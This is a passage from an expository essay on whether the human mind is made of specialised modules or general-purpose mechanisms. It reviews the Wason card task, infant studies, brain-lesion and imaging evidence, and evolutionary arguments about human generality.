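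Samuels also notices that they sometimes describe a module as a separate computer and sometimes as something more like one program among many. A single laptop can run a word processor and a game of Tetris, so specialised programs don't require specialised machines. Like Fodor's two adding machines, the two kinds of mind might give the same answers, which makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment.

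### Too many possibilities to search

The last of the three arguments concerns time.

1. A purely general system has no built-in guidance about which possibilities matter, so it must consider every one it can describe.
2. The number of possibilities grows exponentially as problems become more complicated.
3. Living creatures have only a short time in which to act.
4. Therefore, a purely general system could not have solved the problems our ancestors faced.

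The growth is very fast. If a plan has eight steps and there are ten options at each, there are 100 million possible plans.

The first premise is the weak point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuels later replied that a system can have access to all its information without examining all of it. For example, people use libraries without reading every book. A general system might also use shortcuts that apply to any subject, such as first trying whatever worked last time.

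A defender of modules can ask how the system selects which shortcut to use, or which book to take down. Fodor agrees that this is a serious problem. He thinks nobody knows how a computer-like process could pick out what is relevant from everything a person believes. But he also thinks people obviously do this, so he concludes that the mind is not entirely a computer of the familiar kind. Cosmides and Tooby conclude instead that it is made of modules.

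Sperber suggests that the mind could bring up a relevant fact without a general process that searches memory. Suppose he wakes up and sees that the street is wet. Normally he would infer that it has rained, but not if he remembers that today is the first of the month, when the council washes the street. Many modules could compete for limited mental resources, and the date might come to mind simply because it is especially noticeable. Sperber admits that this is speculative. The competition would also have to work across every subject, which makes it look rather like a general mechanism itself.

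### Who sorts the mail?

In his 2000 book, Fodor adds a further objection, which he calls the input problem. If the mind has a module for social exchanges, something must decide which of the things a person sees and hears are social exchanges. Whatever does this has to examine everything, so it can't be specialised. A mind made only of modules would therefore have no way to direct inputs to the right module.

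The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme floats among thousands of kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit it, without needing anything to deliver them. Mental modules might likewise share a common pool of information, each responding when something matches its template. This seems to answer the objection, but it requires each module to have a reliable template, and recognising that someone has made an offer is often harder than recognising the shape of a molecule.

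### What is left of the word "module"

As massive modularity spread, its defenders dropped more and more of Fodor's nine features of a module. Carruthers at first kept five and later even fewer. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Robert Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation alone.

Fodor complained that anything with its own box in a psychologist's diagram would then be a module. Sperber suggests requiring that a module also be a distinct adaptation with its own evolutionary history. This excludes some things, but working out the separate history of a mental process is very difficult.

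An example from Fodor's 2000 book shows how little the word "module" may exclude. The example is a mechanism that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and always concludes "q". Fodor denies that it is a module, because it works on beliefs about any subject, from numbers to plants. Sperber counts it as a perfect example of a module, because it is like a reflex and ignores any evidence that "q" is false. But a mechanism that serves every subject is a horizontal faculty, which Descartes could have accepted. If such mechanisms count as modules, a mind could consist of modules and still be fairly uniform.

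David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides have mostly been talking about different things, one about specialised function and the other about closure to information. Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that many people on both sides also care about domain specificity and disagree about how much of it the mind contains. He is right that a factual question remains, and the most popular way of trying to answer it has been a card puzzle.

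### Four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter, since the rule concerns vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason combined results from 128 people and found that only 4% had chosen the right pair, while nearly half had chosen A and 4.

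People do much better with some other rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old a person was. About three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

The students may have met this rule before, so Cosmides used unfamiliar rules in experiments she published in 1989. In one story, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Cassava is a scarce luxury and only married men have tattoos, so an untattooed man who eats it is a cheat. About three-quarters of people solved this version, but only about a quarter solved it when the story presented the same rule as a description of people's habits.

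Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, the cards to check are now the tattooed man and the man eating something else. Most people still picked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. They were looking for cheats, even though the reversed rule required checking the other two cards. In 1992 Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found a similar pattern with a rule that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. People who imagined being employees checked whether the firm was cheating, and people who imagined being the employer checked whether the employees were.

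### Three explanations of the same result

Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats in social exchange. Before that, in 1985, the American psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had suggested a broader explanation, in which people learn general schemas. One schema covers any rule that permits an action only if some condition is met, and people using it check anyone who takes the action and anyone who fails to meet the condition. Cheng and Holyoak tested this with a rule that mentioned only "action A" and "precondition P", and 61% of people solved the task, compared with 19% for an ordinary card rule.

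That is hard to explain by cheat detection, since an action called A offers no obvious benefit to steal. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing rubber gloves to clean up blood, even though someone who breaks this rule endangers himself and cheats nobody. Cosmides and Tooby answer that people have another mechanism for avoiding hazards. This may be true, but adding a mechanism for each new kind of rule people handle well makes the theory harder to refute.

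Other results count against a single permission schema. Gigerenzer and Hug used the rule that anyone staying overnight in a mountain hut must bring firewood. About nine in ten people chose the right cards when they were looking for cheats, but only about half did when they were checking whether the rule was in force. In later experiments by Cosmides and her colleagues, people were worse at finding violations that were innocent mistakes or did not benefit the rule-breaker. A permission schema should apply equally in all these cases.

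Brain damage provides another test. In 2002 Valerie Stone and her colleagues described a patient, R.M., who solved about 70% of problems about safety rules but only 39% of problems about social exchange. The problems were closely matched, so general difficulty in reasoning doesn't explain the gap. However, R.M. was a single case with extensive damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such deficits come with other social impairments, so he may have lost something much broader than an ability to detect cheats.

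Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a third explanation in 1995. They argued that people understand the rule as they would any remark in conversation and choose the cards that seem relevant to it, hardly reasoning about the logic of the task. A rule about drinking brings to mind an underage drinker, who breaks it, while a rule about vowels brings to mind a vowel with an even number, which fits it. If so, a suitable story should make even a rule about letters and numbers easy. In one of their experiments, the story was that somebody had just repaired a faulty card-printing machine. More than half of the participants chose the correct cards, although the story involved no social exchange. Sperber believes in massive modularity, so he was not arguing against modules in general.

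Fodor makes a simpler objection in his 2000 book. In the vowel puzzle, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the beer problem, they take the rule for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. These are different tasks, so the second could be easier for reasons unrelated to evolution. This is a good objection to comparisons between the beer and vowel problems, but not to the mountain hut comparison, which involves different motives for breaking the same rule.

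The effect of content is very reliable. Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird analysed 228 experiments in 2018 and found that people solved the puzzle much more often when it concerned what somebody may or must do than when it was abstract. Lawrence Sugiyama and his colleagues found that Shiwiar villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon chose the cards that could reveal a cheat about as often as Harvard students did, so the skill doesn't depend on Western schooling. But every society has promises and cheats, so people everywhere have plenty of chances to learn about them. The experiments refute the idea that people apply the same logical rules equally well to every subject, but they don't establish that people evolved a separate mechanism for catching cheats.

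### What babies expect

Babies have had less time to learn, so their expectations are better evidence of what is inborn. The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies have "core knowledge" of a few domains, including objects, number and agents (things that act for a purpose). They expect a solid object to keep existing when it is out of sight and not to pass through another. Researchers usually test this by measuring how long babies look, assuming that they look longer at unexpected events.

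In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and let them see a hand place a second doll there. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Babies who had seen one doll taken away from two looked longer when two remained. Wynn concluded that they could do simple addition and subtraction.

In 2002, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks suggested that babies might look longer at the impossible result because in both cases it matched the number of dolls they had seen at the beginning, and babies sometimes prefer to look at familiar things. A 2017 meta-analysis covering 550 infants found that the effect was real on average but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Even if babies notice a missing doll, they may be keeping track of individual objects rather than adding numbers.

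A famous experiment on agents, which many people took as evidence of an inborn moral sense, has fared worse. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. In a replication published in 2024, 37 laboratories tested 567 infants, and only 49% chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance.

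That failure concerns a preference for helpers and doesn't weaken the evidence that babies expect people to reach for things they want. The evidence about objects is even stronger. Newly hatched chicks, whose experience researchers can control completely, also keep track of objects that are out of sight. So at least one other animal has some knowledge of objects without long experience, and it would be surprising if human babies started with none.

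Core knowledge is better evidence against content-independence than against uniformity, because babies may be born with several bodies of knowledge and a single way of using them. Samuels cites Susan Carey and Spelke's claim that people have inborn systems of knowledge as an example of what his library might contain.

### Modules that grow

The British psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith agreed that adults have specialised mechanisms but doubted that babies do. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that infants start with small biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, which give some parts of the brain more experience of one kind of material. In her account, those parts gradually become modules as they get better at handling that material and do less of anything else.

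Williams syndrome became an important test. People with this rare condition lack about 25 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. Most have a learning disability and great difficulty drawing or copying patterns, but many speak fluently and recognise faces well. To some psychologists, the genetic damage seemed to have spared modules for language and faces while destroying one for space.

Adults with Williams syndrome usually have better vocabularies than adults with Down's syndrome but are worse with numbers. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues found a different pattern in young children in a 1999 study led by Sarah Paterson. Toddlers with the two conditions were about equally behind in understanding words. Infants with Williams syndrome could tell two objects from three, while infants with Down's syndrome had trouble. If Williams syndrome had simply spared a language module and damaged a number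 module, the adult pattern should have been visible from the beginning.

The evidence about faces is less clear. Karmiloff-Smith argued that people with Williams syndrome get normal scores on face tests in an unusual way, by examining features one by one instead of the face as a whole. A 2003 study by Helen Tager-Flusberg and her colleagues found that people with the syndrome do perceive faces as wholes, much as other people do. Normal scores may therefore reflect normal processing in at least some cases, but the scores alone can't show that a module developed normally.

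Karmiloff-Smith's view counts against inborn modules, but it doesn't imply that adults use the same mechanisms for everything. If a flexible brain develops separate mechanisms for faces and words through years of experience, an adult uses different processes for each, even though a newborn may not.

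## Specialised and general regions in the brain

If Karmiloff-Smith is right, an adult's brain should contain specialised parts. Researchers look for them by studying which abilities people lose after a brain injury and by scanning healthy people to see which regions become active during a task. They have found regions that deal mainly with one kind of material and others that help with almost any difficult task.

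### What a double dissociation shows

Suppose Carol has a stroke and can no longer recognise faces, though she still recognises tools and furniture. She may have lost a process that only faces require. But, as with L.M.'s loss of motion vision, a single case can't rule out that she lost the ability because recognising faces is harder.

Now suppose Dev's injury has the opposite effect, so that he recognises his cousin but not a chair. If faces were just harder to recognise than objects, this shouldn't happen. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the standard example is that damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

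*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* formalises this reasoning in a short proof. Suppose skill with faces and skill with objects both depend on one quantity, *p*, and more *p* never makes either skill worse. Carol does worse than Dev with faces, so she must have less *p* than Dev, but Dev does worse than Carol with objects, so he must have less *p* than Carol. These can't both be true, so a single quantity of this kind can't explain both cases.

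Two skills that show a double dissociation may still share most of their machinery, because damage to a part that only one of them uses can impair that skill and spare the other. A double dissociation also doesn't show that either skill is inborn. After a stroke, some people can still write but no longer read, and others can still read but no longer write, even though people invented writing only about five thousand years ago.

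Inferring separate modules is also risky. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut described damaging a simulated network that had learned the meanings of written words. Damage to one set of connections mostly harmed its performance on abstract words, and severe damage to another mostly harmed its performance on concrete words, although neither set handled only one kind. Similarly, a model in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between verbal and spatial memory tasks without having a separate store for each.

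Specialists still disagree about how much such cases prove. *The modular mind and psychiatry* describes dissociations as compelling support for mental modules, while *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) says they may result from changes in how a distributed network recruits and controls its parts.

### Faces

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned people who were looking at photographs of faces and common objects. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active parts of the brain. In 12 of 15 people, a patch on the underside of the brain, now called the fusiform face area, responded more strongly to faces than to objects. In further tests on some of these people, it also responded more strongly to faces than to houses or hands, so it wasn't responding to just any set of similar things or body part.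 According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, about half of the people had the area only on the right side and the others had it on both.

A scan shows that a region is active, but not that a person needs it. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and his colleagues got more direct evidence by passing a weak current through electrodes over this region in a man with epilepsy. He said the doctor's face had turned into somebody else's while everything else stayed the same.

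Brain injuries provide the double dissociation. In 1993 Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington described W.J., who could no longer recognise people's faces after several strokes. He took up sheep farming and remembered photographs of sheep's faces better than photographs of human faces. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues described C.K., who had great trouble recognising objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. When shown a painting of a face made of vegetables, he saw the face but often missed the vegetables. He did much worse with upside-down faces, which suggests that the process he had kept is tuned to upright faces.

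Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their colleagues have proposed that the "face area" serves expertise in general. Almost everyone has years of practice at telling faces apart, and birdwatchers also have years of practice with warblers. If Gauthier and Tarr are right, the region is a horizontal faculty for making fine distinctions among similar things.

Some scans support the view that the fusiform face area responds to expertise as well as to faces. According to *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research*, the region becomes more selective for cars, birds, chess or greebles (invented objects that researchers train people to tell apart) in people who are experts on them. Greebles look a little like faces, and *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* considers whether this resemblance explains the result.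 Resemblance to faces is a less plausible explanation for chess.

The patients are harder to explain with the expertise theory. In 2014 Constantin Rezlescu and his colleagues reported that two people who were face-blind after brain damage learned to identify greebles as well as anyone else. Another face-blind patient, W.J., became good at telling sheep apart. These people had lost something important for recognising faces, but could still become experts at recognising other things.

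The findings from scans and patients are compatible if the region can help with cars or chess but only face recognition depends on it heavily. *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness* points out that regions active during face processing also respond to other things to varying degrees. The face area is therefore domain-specific only in degree.

### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

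The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues find each person's language regions by comparing their brain activity when they read sentences with their activity when they read lists of made-up words. These regions lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. According to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, only one of them responded to arithmetic, working memory tasks or the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word and ignores the word itself.

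The language regions also respond very little when people sort objects into categories. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, they responded no more to this task than to made-up words. Computer code is a more demanding test because, like language, it has symbols and rules for combining them. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* compared problems in two programming languages, Python and ScratchJr, with the same problems written as sentences, and found that understanding code depends mainly on regions outside the language network. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, logic and mathematics also activated frontal and parietal regions, whereas language activated its usual network in the left hemisphere.

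*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) tested whether the brain's language regions respond to sentences only because of the task people are given. In the study, 52 people read sentences and made-up words under six sets of instructions, from just reading to answering questions about meaning. The same regions responded to sentences under all six, though somewhat more strongly when people had to think about the meaning.

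If reasoning required these regions, severe aphasia (loss of language) should destroy it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who had trouble using word order to tell who did what in sentences like "The man killed the lion". Yet they could still use the order of numbers to tell a subtraction from its reverse, and they could solve sums with brackets.

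Three people can't show that aphasia always spares reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether it lowers scores on Raven's matrices, the puzzles with missing shapes. Large strokes often damage neighbouring regions too. These men had also used language for decades before they fell ill, so their cases show that an adult can do some reasoning without much grammar, but not that a child could learn arithmetic without language.

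### Regions that respond to many kinds of difficulty

Unlike the language network, the regions next to it become more active during many kinds of hard task, so the British neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the multiple-demand system. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes nine patches, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. According to *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*, activity rises when people have to remember more, switch between tasks, keep track of extra subgoals or resist a tempting wrong answer.

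Researchers usually compare an easy and a hard version of the same task, so that only the difficulty changes. Fedorenko and her colleagues did this with spatial memory, verbal memory, arithmetic and the Stroop task, among others. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* notes that they looked for overlap between the tasks within each person's brain. This matters because averaging many brains can make neighbouring regions look like one.

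In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, people remembered either sights or sounds. Making the task harder produced essentially the same pattern of extra activity for both. The general regions lay immediately beside others that responded more to sights or to sounds, and the two kinds of region may exchange information. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* describes a similar arrangement for more abstract subjects. A network that responds to different kinds of memory load borders three others that specialise in sentences, other people's thoughts, and remembering or imagining events.

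These regions are good candidates for the horizontal faculties that Kovacs and Conway's theory requires. But a region can serve many subjects without processing them all in the same way. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025) reports that the regions represent rules differently depending on whether people hear or see them. Logic activates parts of the frontal lobes that mathematics does not. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, describe demands that are common to many tasks but deactivate these regions.

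### Damage and fluid intelligence

Activity in these regions could just be a sign of effort, so researchers have asked whether damage to them makes people worse at solving new problems. Older evidence was puzzling because people with frontal damage often kept a normal IQ. *Binet's Error* gives Duncan's explanation that ordinary IQ tests also measure crystallised intelligence. Someone with frontal damage may still know plenty of words but have trouble organising an unfamiliar task. Duncan noticed that such people can understand and remember an instruction but still fail to follow it.

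In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) studied 80 people with injuries to limited areas of the brain. Damage to the frontal and parietal regions that are active during tests of fluid intelligence predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

Because language regions lie close by, damage to them might have been the real cause. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this with the same 80 people in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They scanned healthy volunteers to map both systems, then worked out how much of each patient's injury fell in each system. They used each patient's age and score on a reading test, which brain damage usually affects little, to estimate how well the patient would have solved the puzzles before the injury.

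Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand system lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language system had almost no correlation with the loss (0.04). Another test asked people to name as many words as they could that began with a given letter. After adjustment for IQ, language damage predicted worse scores on this test (−0.28), but multiple-demand damage did not. This double dissociation holds across a whole group of patients, which makes it more convincing than one based on a pair of unusual cases.

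The effect is modest, though, since a correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients. The study also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about the most severe damage to language.

Larger studies have produced a more confusing picture.

| Study | Patients | What they measured | Damage that went with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolgar and colleagues | 80 | Fluid intelligence, on two puzzle tests | Multiple-demand regions |
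| Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* | 227 | Raven's matrices | Frontal lobes, especially the right |
| Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* | 247 | Analogies, deductions and Raven's matrices | Mainly the right frontal lobe |
| Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected* | 473 | *g*, from a broad set of tests | Left temporal and parietal regions, and the white matter beneath |

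Cipolotti and colleagues gave people 12 of Raven's problems. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, people with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, people with left frontal damage 7.7 and people with right frontal damage 6.5. The amount of damage to the multiple-demand system made no difference. However, only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to that system, a small comparison group. The researchers also measured the share of each injury that fell inside the system, which counts a tiny injury wholly inside it for more than a huge one half inside, although the huge one destroys far more of the system. The result seriously challenges Duncan's theory but doesn't refute it.

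Mole and colleagues found that the right frontal lobe matters for several kinds of reasoning. In one test, people chose which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same rule as a third set. Healthy people got 79% right and people with right frontal damage 63%. Nearly everyone did well when they only had to match sets by appearance, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the gap. In another test, people judged whether a conclusion followed. For example, knowing that Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy doesn't tell you which of the two women does better. People with right frontal damage got only 48% of such questions right, compared with 66% after left frontal damage. Mole and colleagues suggest that these problems require people to keep several new ideas in mind at once. Many of the patients who took Raven's test had also been in Cipolotti's study, so the two studies are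 not fully independent.

Sozer and colleagues found *g* elsewhere in the brain, mostly on the left. They used many tests, about as many verbal as visual, whereas Raven's puzzles contain no words, which could explain some of the disagreement. They don't claim to know why *g* appears on the left. An older study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), linked *g* to frontal and parietal regions and the connections between them. Damage to connections can disrupt many distant regions, so an injury may lower *g* without destroying any region that does general thinking.

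Sozer and colleagues also showed why general and specialised losses are easy to confuse. Two of their patients had low scores for visual and spatial ability. One had damage on the right side of the brain, average *g* and a specific problem with spatial ability. The other had damage on the left side and low *g*, but intact spatial ability after accounting for *g*. When the researchers removed the effect of *g* from everyone's scores, the brain maps for language, memory, speed and spatial ability overlapped less. This is evidence that the brain has both general and specialised resources, although the result depends partly on the statistical model used to separate them.

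### Giving cortex a new job

Each part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, normally receives a particular kind of information. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons changed this in newborn ferrets. They destroyed one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that relay station, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

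In 2000 Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported that cells in this auditory cortex had come to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly. The ferrets could also use the new pathway. They learned to respond one way to lights and another to sounds, and still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay. They lost this ability when the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

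Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that people read too much into this. Detecting a light is a simple task, which the ferrets could do without using the cells that respond to angles. Perhaps the auditory cortex went on doing what it always does, with a different input, which is a good reason to doubt that it became visual cortex. But if auditory cortex can process signals from the eyes without changing much, the two areas must work in fairly similar ways. That is some support for uniformity, at least in the early stages of perception.

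Blindness is a natural version of the experiment. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and his colleagues found that the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age became active when they read Braille by touch. The next year, Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues briefly disrupted that cortex with magnetic pulses, and blind readers made more mistakes. In 2000 researchers described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes on both sides of her visual cortex, although she could still feel the dots. In 2011 Marina Bedny and her colleagues reported that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to spoken language.

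It is less clear how much the cortex has changed. In a 2008 study, sighted people wore blindfolds for five days, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. The effect disappeared within a day after they took the blindfolds off. New long-distance connections could hardly grow and vanish so quickly, so touch signals must already have had some route to visual cortex. Years of blindness may strengthen routes that everyone has. Even so, the woman who lost her ability to read Braille had evidently come to depend on visual cortex for a task that sighted people do without it.

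### How general learning can produce specialised regions

Parts of the cortex could share a way of learning and become specialised because they receive different information. Similarly, if two equally able apprentices learn in exactly the same way, but one works in a bakery and the other in a garage, they will not be able to do each other's jobs ten years later. In AI language models, one general method of training also produces some units that respond mainly to language.

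Faces may be an example, if babies' tendency to look at them gives the cortex the practice that Karmiloff-Smith's account requires. According to *Visual Neuropsychology in Development*, that tendency probably depends on structures beneath the cortex. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues tested whether the practice matters by raising monkeys whose caretakers wore masks, so that the monkeys never saw a face. The monkeys didn't develop the usual face regions, but they did develop regions that respond to hands.

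Practice alone doesn't explain why the face region appears in roughly the same place in most people. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and their colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced a stronger response near where sighted people have their face region. The participants had touched real faces before, so the region may not have existed at birth. But they had never seen a face, which suggests that the brain's early wiring helps determine where a specialised region forms.

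## How humans came to master subjects they did not evolve for

Natural selection could have given people special equipment for recognising faces and learning languages, because our ancestors had to do both. But people also build rockets, which our ancestors never had to do, and this may be the strongest reason to think that human intelligence is general.

### The argument from novelty

The argument runs as follows.

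1. Natural selection shaped the human mind through the problems that our ancestors faced.
2. Our ancestors never faced problems in rocketry or calculus.
3. Humans have mastered both.
4. Therefore, some human capacity reaches beyond the problems for which it evolved.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, puzzled over a version of this question in 1870. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) recounts that Wallace thought natural selection could only have given early humans a brain slightly better than an ape's, but that they had one almost as good as a philosopher's. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development. Few scientists now accept his answer, but they still need to explain how humans came to have such a brain.

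The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a modern version in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither can do what the other does, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the versatility of human minds rather than any special instinct.

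Yudkowsky and Soares say that generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could not even play draughts, whereas a variant of the first program to master the board game Go also broke records in chess. Humans are far more general than either, though they can't learn to do everything physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. As a rough guide, they suggest judging generality by how much something can learn rather than how much it already knows.

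To explain what better learning might be like, they imagine two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps design streets for another town.

The example shows why understanding is more useful than memorised answers, but Beth's understanding consists of specific knowledge about one town. Her map doesn't cover the next town, so she will need to learn a new map there. Navigation is also a standard example of a specialised ability, since many animals that could never learn algebra do it very well.

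The argument leaves open whether the far-reaching capacity is a single process and whether it depends on knowledge of the subject. Researchers have offered at least four explanations of this capacity, which can be compared using a simple example. Ella, who is seven, is learning to add 47 and 38 on paper. She adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 1, 4 and 3 to get 8, so her answer is 85. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for adding in columns.

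### Specialised programs that improvise together

Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of intelligence. One is dedicated intelligence, which a mental program has if it is well designed for a fixed set of problems that affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction. The visual system, for example, corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow both at noon and at sunset. It can't correct for the sodium lamps in some car parks, which make red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

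A system has improvisational intelligence if it also has parts designed to exploit conditions that are new, local or temporary. For example, a driver can find her red car under the sodium lamps by remembering that she parked it near the exit. Cosmides and Tooby's own example is the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, who poison their arrows with a beetle that is toxic only as a larva. Most people have never encountered this beetle, so humans can't have evolved a mechanism for using it.

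Cosmides and Tooby call improvisational intelligence, the ability to exploit new and local conditions, an enigma. Natural selection can build a complex mechanism only if the conditions that make it useful last for many generations and hold across most of the places where the species lives. New and local conditions do neither, so it is hard to see how a mechanism for exploiting them could evolve.

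Part of their tentative answer is William James's point that having more instincts makes a creature more flexible. A situation can also be new as a whole even if all its elements belong to old categories. The same man is a physical object, an animal, somebody's son and a person with beliefs, and each description allows different inferences.

But combining information is risky, because much of it holds only within limits. "The mushrooms here are edible" is useful here, but acting on it three miles away could be fatal. If Bo wrongly believes that his arrows are at the camp, you can use his belief to predict where he will go but not to find the arrows. Mistakes also spread to the conclusions drawn from them. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that people have a "scope syntax", machinery that labels information with the conditions under which it holds and controls where in the mind it can go.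 The same machinery would let a parent imagine a baby grabbing a knife without believing that it has happened.

Column addition needs labels of this kind. The 4 in Ella's sum means forty only because it is in the left-hand column. The 1 she carries belongs to this sum, and if she also adds it to the next sum, she will get that one wrong.

Cosmides and Tooby have better evidence for the specialised programs than for the scope syntax. They cite research in which children saw a character, Charlie, looking at one of four sweets. Typical three-year-olds said Charlie wanted the sweet he was looking at. Autistic people could tell which sweet he was looking at but often couldn't say which one he wanted. Some people with this difficulty have a normal IQ, which suggests that understanding other people requires something ordinary IQ tests don't measure. This research doesn't explain how a mind combines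 its specialised programs on a new problem, and Cosmides and Tooby suspect nobody can fully explain that yet.

### Working memory and analogy

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, object that a scope syntax is itself general. If the same machinery can label beliefs about mushrooms, arrows and sums, it serves every subject, which makes it a horizontal faculty in the terms of the older debate.

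They think natural selection favoured general mechanisms because our ancestors lived through rapid and irregular changes of climate. They agree with Cosmides and Tooby that a completely blank mind could not have survived, but they think inborn motives can give general mechanisms enough guidance by setting goals without fixing the methods. A hungry child, for example, concentrates on what might bring food and knows she has succeeded when the hunger stops.

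Chiappe and MacDonald emphasise the mechanisms of working memory and analogy. To see how an atom resembles the solar system, a student must ignore what the sun and planets look like and keep in mind how they are related. In a 2000 study they cite, people solved analogy problems while generating random numbers. Their answers relied less on relations and more on superficial resemblance, as we would expect if analogy depends on working memory.

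People can use analogy to apply a solution from one subject to a very different one, but they often fail to notice the connection. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People were more likely to find it if they had read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. However, most of those who had read the story didn't use it until the researchers hinted that it might help.

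Analogy also depends on existing knowledge. Chiappe and MacDonald describe pigeons that had learned, in separate lessons, to push a box and to peck at a toy banana. These birds combined the two skills to solve a new problem that required both, but birds that had learned only one skill could not solve it. So even if the process that combines skills is general, it can only combine skills the bird already has.

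Ella uses working memory when she keeps track of the carried 1 and resists writing 15 under the right-hand column. Chiappe and MacDonald adopt the psychologist David Geary's distinction between primary abilities, such as speaking and judging small quantities, which children develop without formal teaching, and secondary abilities, such as reading and school mathematics. Children have to practise secondary abilities, and adults often have to coax or bribe them to do it. These abilities are also closely related to general intelligence (*g*), at least at first. Research from 1988 found that *g* matters most early in learning a skill, and that its effect disappears with enough practice at a consistent task.

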